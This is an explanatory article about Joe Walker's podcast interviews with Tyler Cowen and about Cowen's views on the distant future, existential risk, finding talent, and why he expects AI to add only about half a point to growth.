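# Joe Walker's interviews with Tyler Cowen, and Cowen's views on AI and risk

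## Which interviews did Joe Walker record with Tyler Cowen, and did they discuss AI?

Joe Walker, an Australian podcaster, has interviewed the American economist Tyler Cowen at least twice, in 2020 and 2022. The conversations cover economic growth, the distant future and the search for talented people, but include almost nothing about artificial intelligence. The 2022 transcript has no passage on AI. For the 2020 interview, Walker published a list of 47 topics, none of them about AI, and a reading list that includes *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Cowen has said a good deal about AI in other interviews and in his own writing.

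An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The AI doom argument is that AI more capable than people would probably escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's book is the best-known early extended treatment of that danger. The Great Stagnation is Cowen's name for the slowdown since about 1973 in the growth of Western productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and other inputs. It is also the title of his book setting out the idea.

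### Walker and Cowen

Walker's show was called The Jolly Swagman Podcast when Cowen appeared on it, and Castbox's *The Joe Walker Podcast* page still lists the old name below the new one. Winamp's *The Jolly Swagman Podcast* page has an older description of Walker as a former political speechwriter helping to build a startup backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor in young technology companies. His guests have included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher Peter Singer and the biochemist Katalin Karikó, and since 2025 much of the show has covered Australian public policy. He prepares heavily, and in January 2025 he released an episode about how he researches a guest. CastFox, a podcast analytics site, estimates that a new episode reaches 15,000 to 50,000 listeners in its first month.

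Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, also introduced him on a podcast as director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason. Mercatus produces his interview show, Conversations with Tyler, and houses Emergent Ventures, his grant programme for promising people and projects. He co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which he writes with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. By the time of the second interview, Walker read the blog and had tried hiring questions from Cowen's latest book on his own job applicants.

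### The record of the two interviews

| | Episode 104 | Episode 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Back To The Future* | *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce* |
| Recording date | No published date | 18 May 2022 |
| Publication date | 4 November 2020 | 31 December 2022 |
| Length | 88 min 52 s | 48 min 21 s |
| Occasion | None stated; many questions concern Cowen's earlier books | Cowen's new book *Talent*, with Daniel Gross |
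| Text on Walker's website | Topic list and links, no transcript | Full transcript |
| AI content | No AI question in the topic list; a link to *Superintelligence* | None |

Walker released the first interview on 4 November 2020, according to *The Joe Walker Podcast*'s episode feed. The two men discuss who will win the US presidential election, held on 3 November, so they evidently spoke before the result was clear. They also discuss the Pentagon's release of UFO videos at the end of April 2020. The interview therefore dates from the first months of the pandemic, and several questions concern the American and British response to it. The episode is number 104 on Walker's website but 108 in the feed.

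The second interview has a firmer date. Walker says he recorded it on 18 May 2022. Cowen's remark during the interview that hearings on UFOs had taken place "today" fits that date, because the US House of Representatives held such a hearing on 17 May, Washington time, which overlaps with 18 May in Sydney.

Walker released the episode seven and a half months after recording it, and a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He and Cowen had spoken half a year before ChatGPT brought large language models to a mass public, so the absence of AI from their conversation was not a deliberate omission at the height of public excitement. Cowen linked to the episode in January 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *I appear on the Jolly Swagman podcast*, and reproduced a note from Walker listing ten of the subjects they had covered. The list includes the poet John Keats, a Sumerian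 joke and what Obi-Wan Kenobi should have told Anakin Skywalker, but not AI.

Cowen ended the 2022 conversation by saying he looked forward to their next chat, but as of 21 May 2026 Walker had released no further interview with him. In the meantime Walker talked to two people from Cowen's circle at George Mason: Shruti Rajagopalan, who runs the Indian branch of Emergent Ventures, in November 2023, and the economist Bryan Caplan in May 2024. In August 2025 he released an episode with the economists Greg Kaplan and Michael Brennan on Australia's "Great Stagnation", a phrase borrowed from Cowen. His three interviews released in May 2026 form a series on Australian immigration.

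### How much AI the conversations contain

In the transcript of their 2022 interview, The Jolly Swagman Podcast's *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, neither Walker nor Cowen mentions AI, its effect on the economy or any danger from it. Technology comes up only in passing. Cowen says that the internet has made writers less dependent on critics for lasting fame, that Emergent Ventures finds its applicants through Twitter and word of mouth, and that the United States is good at developing vaccines. He also puts the probability that some UFO sightings are alien drone probes at 10% or more, though well below 50%.

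The book's subject, talent, could have led to a discussion of AI, as it did in Cowen's later conversation with Joel Hellermark, the founder of the AI company Sana. In Sana's summary of that episode, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen explains why traits such as initiative and judgment may become more valuable when intelligence is abundant. He didn't connect those traits with AI when he discussed them with Walker. The summary also mentions a shift in Cowen's career after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, ten months after the second Walker interview.

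There is less evidence for 2020 because there is no transcript to search. Walker's notes to *Back To The Future* list 47 topics in just under 89 minutes, an average of less than two minutes each, so a sustained exchange about AI would very probably have its own entry. A remark of a sentence or two might well have been left out, and the link to Bostrom's book is a reason to think that somebody made one.

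The position of the link to *Superintelligence* is a weak clue to where in the interview the book might have come up. Walker's links follow the order of his topics fairly closely, with works on utilitarianism near the top, books on growth next, and the works of Keynes and Hayek towards the end. *Superintelligence* is between a survey of house prices and the first Keynes title. If the pattern holds, any mention of the book came during the part on housing bubbles, non-conformity and radical uncertainty, long after the opening discussion of why people should care about the distant future, where one would expect existential risk to arise. This is a guess based on the order of a list. Either man could have brought the book up, or Walker may simply have added it as further reading, so the link is no basis for attributing to Cowen an opinion on Bostrom's argument.

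Several of the 2020 questions come close to the subject of AI. Walker asked whether ideas are getting harder to find, and which measure Cowen would use to decide whether the Great Stagnation had ended. Both questions could lead to a discussion of technologies that might speed up research or growth. AI was not obscure at the time, as OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, a few months earlier. But the list includes only Walker's questions, so it doesn't show whether Cowen mentioned AI in either answer.

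### Walker's conversations about AI with other guests

Walker has discussed AI with other guests, though his clearest examples date from after both Cowen interviews. In December 2023 he hosted the physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker for what he billed as their first public dialogue. Its title mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and "P(Doom)", slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. Both guests had appeared separately in 2022, Deutsch in April and Pinker in December, in episodes Walker advertised as conversations about Bayesian reasoning and about human rationality, with no mention of AI. AI became the headline topic with these guests only a year later, so timing is a plausible explanation for its absence from the 2022 Cowen interview as well.

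Walker's interview with Larry Summers in October 2024 comes closer to the questions he had put to Cowen. Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, was then on the board of OpenAI, and Walker asked him whether AI could start a new and much faster period of economic growth, as the Industrial Revolution did. Summers had already come up in the 2020 conversation with Cowen, as the economist who revived secular stagnation, the theory that rich economies suffer from a lasting shortage of demand. There is no record of Walker asking Cowen about AI and growth. Lack of time does not explain the difference, since the Summers episode runs for 48 minutes and 52 seconds, only half a minute longer than the second one with Cowen.

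Walker has since discussed the political effects of AI with other guests. In April 2025, in front of an audience in Sydney, he and Ken Henry, a former head of the Australian Treasury, discussed how AGI could reshape the public service. On 31 July 2025 he released a 78-minute interview with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which CastFox lists as *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, a play on the title of Fukuyama's book *The End of History and the Last Man*. They discuss biotechnology, AI and the politics of a world where technology has altered human nature.

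## What did Cowen tell Walker about growth, the distant future and talent?

Cowen and Walker talked mainly about economic growth and the distant future in 2020, and about how to recognise talented people in 2022. The 2020 interview has no transcript, but Cowen had already given his views on many of Walker's questions in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), in his own summary of it, and in a long September 2018 interview with Rob Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers.

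### The case for caring about the distant future

Early in *Back To The Future*, Walker asked why anyone should care about the distant future. Cowen had summarised his answer a year earlier in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), an online magazine of debates. He wants societies to hold to two principles, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. His case for growth starts from the problem that nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen looks for a comparison in which the weighing is easy. Almost everyone would be better off in the Denmark of today than in the Denmark of 1930, so he concludes that a much richer society is better than a much poorer one, and that a higher rate of sustainable growth is good because it leads to the much richer society.

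The argument depends on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms are counted for less than present ones. According to a Cato Institute review of the book (Cato is a libertarian think tank), an ordinary rate of 5% gives one life now the same weight as 1.05^500, or 39,323,261,827, lives in 500 years. A government that applied this rate consistently would save one person today rather than 39 billion people five centuries from now.

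Cowen accepts discounting for a firm's cash flows but not for well-being. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he compared distance in time with distance in space, which most people agree doesn't make a person's suffering matter less. He also imagined astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return in the far future having aged very little. Nobody would take less care of them because their ship was faster. The discount rate for well-being doesn't have to be exactly zero for his purposes, as long as a much better and lasting future has decisive weight in present choices.

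If people in the distant future count fully, small differences in growth matter a great deal. An economy that grows by 2% a year multiplies its income by about 7 over a century (1.02^100). At 3%, it multiplies its income by about 19 (1.03^100), which makes people more than two and a half times richer than they would be at 2%. Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, its living standard in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's.

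These sums hold only if the growth rate stays higher for the whole period. A reform that raises income once by 1%, without changing the growth rate, makes people 1% richer a century later. Cowen says the book's weakest point is the fear that progress is temporary. He told Wiblin that even if there were a 37% chance of history going backwards, the 63% chance of progress would dominate the calculation.

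Cowen thinks rights limit what a society may do for growth. He says that torturing and killing babies would be wrong even if it raised the growth rate, though he calls rights a placeholder in his argument and doesn't try to list them. He wants to maximise what he calls Wealth Plus, which is made up of ordinary output, leisure, work done in the home, environmental quality and whatever a sustainable civilisation requires. The Cato Institute's reviewer doubts that people would agree on what Wealth Plus contains. That objection is weak when comparing Denmark in 1930 with Denmark today, because the gap is enormous, but stronger when comparing two growth paths that differ mostly in leisure and pollution.

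### Uncertainty and the Great Stagnation

Walker also asked why the "epistemic critique" isn't fatal to consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. The critique is that nobody can know the long-run results of anything. As Cowen explained to Wiblin, stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's days and so which children they conceive, perhaps including a future Hitler. His answer is that a large enough goal, such as making the future far richer, stands above this "froth" of uncertainty. That works if the unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad and so give no reason to choose either way. It helps much less with small decisions, where Cowen recommends modesty. The best available growth policy might have a 2% chance of being right when each alternative has 1%.

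A related question on Walker's list was whether rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best results, collapses into act utilitarianism, the view that people should judge each act separately. Cowen conceded to Wiblin that the two may well lead to the same conclusions about growth. He prefers to treat growth as a rule because every exception leaves future people enormously worse off.

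Walker asked several questions about the Great Stagnation, including why 1973 was the turning point and what measure would show that it had ended. On Conversations with Tyler in 2018, Cowen said that growth generally comes in spurts, each driven by a technology with uses across the whole economy. Fossil fuels and machines gave the world cars, planes and electricity, but after a time cars only get so much better, and growth slows until the next breakthrough. He thought the internet and AI might be part of that breakthrough but weren't yet raising growth much. This explains why a slowdown would come at some point, but not why it came in 1973. As evidence that the slowdown was continuing, he cited American growth of 2.7% a year during a strong recovery with a large fiscal stimulus, when many earlier recoveries had reached 4% or more.

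### Growth and existential risk

Growth may raise existential risk, because the research that makes people richer also produces more powerful weapons. Walker's 2020 list of questions doesn't cover this, but other interviewers raised the subject. The timestamps for the Dwarkesh Podcast's July 2020 interview, *Tyler Cowen*, include an entry on weapons of mass destruction and the end of humanity.

Wiblin pressed the objection at length, asking why Cowen concentrated on raising the growth rate rather than on making sure it never fell to zero. He said he would rather see institutions catch up with technology than see technology speed up. Cowen replied that growth and stability usually go together. He said that poor societies get conquered, and that a stagnant United States could neither protect other free countries nor pay for the science needed to deflect an asteroid. Early drafts of *Stubborn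 Attachments* had much more on existential risk. Cowen cut it because other authors had covered the subject, not because he had changed his mind.

He also denied that institutions were falling behind. He said most of the world's growth came from better management and better institutions, and only a small part from new technology. This is a weak answer to Wiblin's worry, because better-run companies in India and China are little evidence that governments can keep dangerous weapons under control.

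Cowen's more practical reply was that nobody knows how to stop. Even if people knew that a society of hobbits would survive and that the present one would probably destroy itself, he argued, creating the hobbit society would take brutal totalitarian rule, which might cause the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car," he said, and he recommended making nuclear weapons and warning systems safer instead. He supported work to prevent nuclear war but thought most people could do more for growth, because they would know where to start.

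In Cato Unbound (2019), the economist Eli Dourado asked more exactly how much growth Cowen would give up for safety. He imagined an action with a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. The average result is 1.5 times present wealth. Dourado expected Cowen to refuse, but argued that refusing every action with some chance of disaster would make growth nearly impossible. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), Cowen said that he would put special weight on the costs of extinction, though he didn't say how much, and would turn down a "double or nothing" bet on the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. He wrote that better institutions serve both growth and safety and cover most real cases, but his book has no solution for cases where the two conflict.

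Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner have since worked out a mathematical version of the reply that stagnation is dangerous too, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Cowen commented on a draft. Their starting model gives each level of technology a yearly risk of catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−R), where R is the yearly risk added up over all the years. At a risk of 0.2% a year, a civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving 50 years and an 82% chance of surviving 100. If it never moves on, its chance falls to about 14% after 1,000 years and continues towards zero. Freezing technology at a dangerous level therefore leads to catastrophe eventually, while moving faster shortens the exposure.

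Wealth strengthens the effect because richer people lose less by giving up some consumption and have a more valuable future to protect. A sensible government therefore spends more on safety as the economy grows, so risk can rise at first and later fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the conditions for their result. Faster progress helps only if technology or policy eventually makes the world much safer. In the basic model, progress must also speed up evenly. If dangerous technologies arrive sooner but protective ones don't, a civilisation that could have survived may be certain to perish. Where the risk comes from the act of developing a technology, going faster only brings the risks forward, while stopping avoids the later ones. So someone who thinks the main danger lies in inventing one particular machine can accept the mathematics and still want to stop.

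In December 2025 Cowen posted the abstract of a newer version on his blog, Marginal Revolution (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025), and called it "self-recommending". In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, but growth above it brings back the trade-off that Dourado asked about.

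The answer also depends on how long civilisation can last. Wiblin argued that almost all possible value lies beyond this galaxy, which would make survival far more important than faster growth. Cowen expects civilisation to end long before people get there. He said faster growth now would benefit billions of people even if everything ended in 10,000 years.

### Finding talented people

In a 2022 interview on The Jolly Swagman Podcast, Walker asked Cowen whether biographies had taught him anything about talent. Cowen replied that "talent spotting is an art, not a science". He compared it with judging paintings, where a rule such as "look for red" is useless, but someone who studies many paintings and discusses them with other clever people gets better at finding undervalued ones. He also thought there were too few biographies of failures. He had written one himself, about three talented Mexican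 brothers who didn't succeed as painters. Alcohol ruined one brother's career, and the other two were unwilling to leave their village and take chances.

Cowen's account of how he noticed Shruti Rajagopalan, who runs the Indian branch of Emergent Ventures, shows how personal his frameworks for judging talent are. As he got to know her, he discovered that she had first-rate taste in Indian classical music, and he took this as a sign that she could handle very complex systems of symbols. He had also known her for almost 15 years before she took the job, and he told Walker that an interviewer can't establish in a week that someone is "non-crazy". The example is Cowen's own account of a choice that worked out, and he admitted that he wasn't sure he could pick out the very best of his grant winners.

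The geography of Emergent Ventures applications surprised Cowen most. He believes that talented people are born everywhere, but that the ambitious ones quickly move to a few predictable places, such as New York, the San Francisco Bay Area, Ontario and southern England. Very few applications came even from Austin, Texas, and fewer came from continental Europe than he had expected. So many came from India that he set up a separate programme there. As a rough comparison, he said that five other emerging economies whose combined population equalled India's might produce five applicants between them. He likened India to Central Europe in the early and middle 20th century. Applications reflect ambition and online connections as well as ability, and Cowen said that he didn't yet know how many of the Indian applicants would do well.

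One of Walker's two prepared test cases was Adam Neumann, the charismatic co-founder of the office-sharing company WeWork, as a possible false positive, someone a talent spotter might wrongly back. Walker asked whether Cowen's co-author Daniel Gross, a venture capitalist, should have invested in 2010. Cowen said that poor business ethics tend to come out in a long conversation. He prefers to ask about moral choices in novels and films, because a direct question about insider trading only gets a rehearsed answer. His example was what Obi-Wan Kenobi should have told Anakin Skywalker before Anakin became Darth Vader. Cowen's own answer was that Obi-Wan should have described how Anakin was likely to end up, since grasping for too much power can leave a person with less.

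The false negative was John Keats, whose poems the critics panned before he died at 25. Cowen thought he would have sent Keats "a wad of money" after half an hour on Zoom asking him about Shakespeare, Marvell, Spenser and Donne. He was already supporting a composer from Azerbaijan on similarly speculative grounds. He said he couldn't prove his guess about Keats. He and Walker also knew how both stories had turned out, so neither case tests whether Cowen's method would have worked at the time.

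### Context, cohesion and Australia

Walker then brought up one of his favourite Cowen ideas, "context is that which is scarce", meaning that people often lack the background that would show them why a fact or an argument matters. Cowen said the idea came from a puzzle about economics. Euclid's geometry is ancient and calculus dates from the 17th century, but a proper understanding of supply and demand, which is easy to teach, arrived only in the middle or late 19th century. He thought people first had to see its importance for understanding the world before they could put the pieces together. This leaves open why they took so long to see it. Cowen also applied the idea to hiring. He had been to Ireland four times, and found that even this slight knowledge of the country made his interviews with Irish applicants go better.

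Near the end, Walker asked whether a country could become more innovative and less conformist without losing its ability to act together. Cowen called it a trade-off. He said the American death rate in the pandemic was about ten times the Australian one because Americans are bad at trusting and obeying social rules, but that they are arguably more innovative per head and good at the kind of cooperation that produces a vaccine. Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule. His answer also fits poorly with his claim to Wiblin that growth and stability usually go together, because here the habits that help innovation make a country worse at handling an emergency.

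Cowen was surprised not to see more talent from Australia. He suggested that life there might be too pleasant, so people competed over living well and faced nothing like the daily struggle of New York. He cautioned that he had seen only Sydney and Melbourne, and that having lived in New Zealand might have influenced his view. Walker agreed and added that Australians tend to put down anyone who stands out.

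### Walker's way of questioning

Walker reads a guest's older books and looks for inconsistencies between them. In *What Price Fame?*, Cowen wrote that some performers shape their style to attract critics, and cited the argument that writers such as Kafka owe part of their reputation to being enigmatic. In *Talent*, he and Gross advise looking for people who have invented their own vocabulary. Walker asked how an invented vocabulary could be a sign of genius if obscurity was also a way to get attention. Cowen said these were versions of the same view, because a writer with a rich private language gives readers more to argue about.

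Walker then asked how to tell a coherent private language from jargon meant to impress. Cowen replied that both were the same thing, done well or badly. This didn't explain how a talent spotter could tell them apart, but Walker said "Yeah, fair enough" and moved on to a seminar that Cowen had run with the investor Peter Thiel. Wiblin, by contrast, told Cowen that he would push him where they disagreed, and repeatedly returned to the danger of extinction. Walker's 2020 list includes some equally hard questions, including one about the economist Dietrich Vollrath's argument that stagnation is a sign of success, but the list doesn't show how far he pressed them.

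## Why does Cowen expect AI to raise economic growth only gradually?

Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to American growth, because an economy needs more than intelligence and shortages of the other things it needs will limit growth. He explained this at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, at a conference in Berkeley on the study of progress. He set out his views on AI and growth in interviews with other hosts and in his own writing, not in his conversations with Walker.

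### Bottlenecks and slow institutions

When Patel asked why AI wouldn't bring growth of 20% a year or more, Cowen pointed to the slow-moving sectors of the American economy. By his rough figures, government consumption is 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6% or 7%. With nonprofits added, these sectors come to about half. If half of an economy grows by 2% a year, the other half has to grow by 38% for the whole to reach 20%. Cowen also thinks replacing organisations that fail to use AI will take some 30 years.

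The fast half also tends to shrink as a share of spending. Economists call this cost disease. When one sector becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and wages rise everywhere, so products from sectors that haven't improved become relatively more expensive. Dominic Coey (2025) illustrates this with an economy that uses only labour to produce houses and code, which people want in equal amounts. At first, half the workers build houses and half write code. If coders become ten times as productive, the economy needs one coder for every ten builders, and output of both goods rises by 82%. Even if coding took no labour, output would only double, because everyone would be building houses at the old pace. Real consumers are more flexible about the proportions they buy, and the example assumes that AI can't build houses.

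A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the output of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a company takes ten months to develop a product, and AI makes four months of the work instantaneous. Development now takes six months, so it is about 1.67 times as fast. A more capable AI can't improve on that unless it also shortens the remaining six months. If AI removes 90% of the original time, the process runs ten times as fast, and if it removes 99%, a hundred times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes when AI takes over the last human steps.

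Cowen (2025) used medicine as an example in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes how fast the American regulator approves them. He also borrowed the O-ring model, in which a team's worst performer sets its output, as when basketball opponents keep attacking the weakest defender. Once AI is good enough, the people working with it become the weakest members of the team, and much of a better model's extra intelligence is wasted.

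Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable clean water, although "the intelligence required for that is not scarce." He thinks rich countries are in a similar position more often than people there like to believe. The example shows that knowing how to do something isn't enough to get it done. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also organise the work and operate the machines.

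Institutions further slow AI's effect on growth. Electricity took up to 40 years to spread into everyday use by firms, governments and people, a process called diffusion. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, but not fast. He invited Patel to sit with a committee planning the use of AI at a middling state university, and predicted that its report would sound like GPT-4. He also expected opposition to grow once AI started to change how the world looks, mostly from people who had prepared their children for a different one. He trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, but relies on people who study diffusion to judge how quickly it will be used.

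### Where the half-point estimate comes from

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen's best guess was that advanced AI would raise American growth by a quarter to half a percentage point a year. He settled on about half a point with Patel in 2024, and repeated that figure in February 2025 but called it "very much a guess".

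An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years ((1.025/1.02)^30 ≈ 1.16). In his column, Cowen wrote that American income per person, then close to $80,000, would reach almost $215,000 after 50 years of 2% growth and almost $275,000 after 50 years of 2.5% growth. He thinks the difference could determine whether the United States avoids a fiscal crisis, and whether most cancers become curable in 30 years or in 70 or 80.

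Cowen bases his estimate on historical comparisons because he doesn't think the standard growth models give reliable answers about AI. British growth averaged about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and only about 2.4% in its best period, from 1831 to 1873. He told Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, that basic software and better inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He agreed that AI is much better than the technology of the 1990s, but said that people's use of it limits the gain.

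That precedent could support a larger estimate than Cowen's half a percentage point. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), credits broadband with about one percentage point of American growth in the late 1990s. Her figure is for output and Cowen's is for productivity, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of measure matters for an estimate as small as his.

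Cowen also pointed out in his column that the development of Korea, China and India brought a vast amount of human intelligence into the world economy, yet American growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been since. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because other causes of the Great Stagnation may have lowered growth at the same time, and growth might have fallen further without the additional researchers.

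### Patel's objections

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers' wages rise because barbershops compete with more productive businesses for the same people, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a wider problem. If an economy has five inputs and gets far more of one, such as intelligence, the other four limit output and each addition is worth less. This answers Patel's objection only for inputs that AI can't supply, and energy and regulatory approval are better examples of those than barbers.

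Patel then brought up a model by the Stanford economist Chad Jones in which more people produce more ideas. If AIs count as people, a tenfold increase in population would bring explosive growth. Cowen said the model relied far too much on a single factor. He pointed to Renaissance Florence, which had only about 60,000 people but whose art is still valuable today because so many things went right at the top. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate.

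Patel asked Cowen whether a world with a tenth of the people could have today's economy. Cowen said no, because organisations that shrink often collapse, while those that grow don't gain in proportion. But Patel seems to have meant a smaller world, not a shrinking one, so Cowen's answer doesn't rebut his point. If fewer people would mean a much poorer world, many more capable minds should make some difference.

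Patel's best historical case was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that China had started from about $200 per person and was still a middle-income country. The low starting point matters because a poor country can copy what richer ones already do. But China's growth also showed that factories, cities and institutions can expand at 10% a year when the know-how is available, and Patel suggested that AI could provide know-how on that scale.

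Near the end, Patel said that his growth model was AIs making more AIs. Cowen replied that the classical economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had studied the same process with people, who multiply quickly but run into diminishing returns because other inputs are scarce. Patel pointed out that the world now has seven billion people and many more ideas as a result. Cowen conceded that Malthus and Ricardo had been too pessimistic, but thought they were right about the effect of scarce inputs.

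### The case for explosive growth

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* defines explosive growth in the usual way, as growth of about 30% a year in the world economy, which would double it every two to three years. The case for it starts with the fact that, unlike earlier technologies such as electricity, AI can do research, including research on AI. A company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow, and those copies can then work on the bottlenecks by designing better chips, cheaper sources of energy, or robots to replace scarce workers.

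The economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this with two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Advances in one field of research speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns counteract these loops, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In one simulation, where AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth accelerates towards infinity.

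The 5% figure is a serious challenge to Cowen because it allows for a world in which most sectors have hardly adopted AI. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but Cowen disputes that it will. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also models how a continuing need for people, computing power or data could break the loop in which AI improves AI. Economic growth may relieve some of these shortages by paying for more computers and data.

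Standard theory doesn't rule out an explosion. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that a textbook model produces one with ordinary-looking numbers, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits the return on more machines. But they think double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- fast automation across the whole economy
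- continued high spending on the goods and services that AI automates
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
- explosive technological progress from automated research

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Their baseline is still far above Cowen's. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 2.5% a year becomes 45% larger.

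Jones, whose earlier model Patel had used against Cowen, now emphasises bottlenecks too. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks still done by people, who improve slowly. He expects these weak links to delay AI's effects but not cancel them, and thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates almost all of the links. After finishing the article, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which develops Claude.

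In a related paper, Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, who have modelled the bottlenecks formally, estimate a smaller near-term effect than Cowen does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their estimate that AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Cowen's half a point of additional growth a year, starting in 2026, would make output about 7% higher by 2040.

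Much of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that they will do it as well as a typical person by about 2030, and calculates that Jones's slow scenario puts this in the 2040s or later. It attributes nearly all of the difference in growth forecasts to this difference in dates. Cowen told Hellermark that most things still happen through human bodies because there are no universal humanoid robots. Such robots would remove one of the bottlenecks he describes, but he also thinks people will have to persuade others, take legal responsibility and deal with politics.

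### What the evidence of 2026 shows

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, without a visible jump in economic growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Skilled forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd found no large effects on output or employment, which matched his own prediction and those of most other forecasters.

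The revenue figure helps explain how both can be true. Patel put the world economy at a hundred-odd trillion dollars, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it. AI use was also widespread but limited. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. But revenue can't grow at its recent pace for long without becoming a large part of the economy. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800% in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026.

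In 2026 Cowen told Hellermark that AI would probably solve many of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each, but that the solutions wouldn't do much for living standards until people turned them into products. In September OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the problems, as Todd notes. The median AI researcher in a survey from December 2024 had expected such a result in about 2054. The mathematics has so far gone the way Cowen expected, but a few months is too short a time to judge the economic part of his prediction.

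Growth hasn't jumped, which fits Cowen's estimate but doesn't refute the case for an explosion. Half a percentage point is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of a few years, and a feedback loop that began in software research would show up in AI's capabilities well before it showed up in national output. The fast progress in capabilities makes the automation of software research more plausible, but leaves open whether hospitals, governments and building sites will change quickly.

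Cowen also thinks official statistics miss some of AI's benefits. An employee who uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours may take the saved time as leisure. A cure for a fatal disease is hard to count as growth because it had no earlier price. He may well be right on both points, but they make his view harder to test, since weak growth figures could mean either that AI had a small effect or that it had a large one the statistics missed.

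### Whether Cowen changed his view in 2025 and 2026

Cowen came to think more highly of AI without changing his growth estimate. He told Patel in 2024 that he saw more potential in AI than a year earlier, and that the Great Stagnation was over. In Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), he said the quality of OpenAI's o3 model was perhaps the year's biggest surprise. He had called o3 AGI when it came out, maybe "tongue-in-cheek", but he also meant it.

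Better models haven't changed his estimate because he doesn't think the quality of AI is what limits growth. In July 2025, Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quoted him as saying that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of other inputs, such as energy, data, regulation and "human stupidity", matter more. The video description of his keynote in New York on 21 May 2026, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), gives the same estimate, with growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%.

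Cowen also expects work to change gradually. In a February 2026 interview with Russ Roberts (Hoover Institution, 2026), he rejected the idea of mass unemployment and predicted new jobs in energy, medical trials and drafting laws for AI. Truck drivers also load cargo and deal with customers, so he thought even their jobs would change fairly slowly. He was more worried about politics, partly because influential professionals might lose income and status. His example was a consulting partner who goes from earning $1.4 million a year to earning $300,000 at an energy company in Houston.

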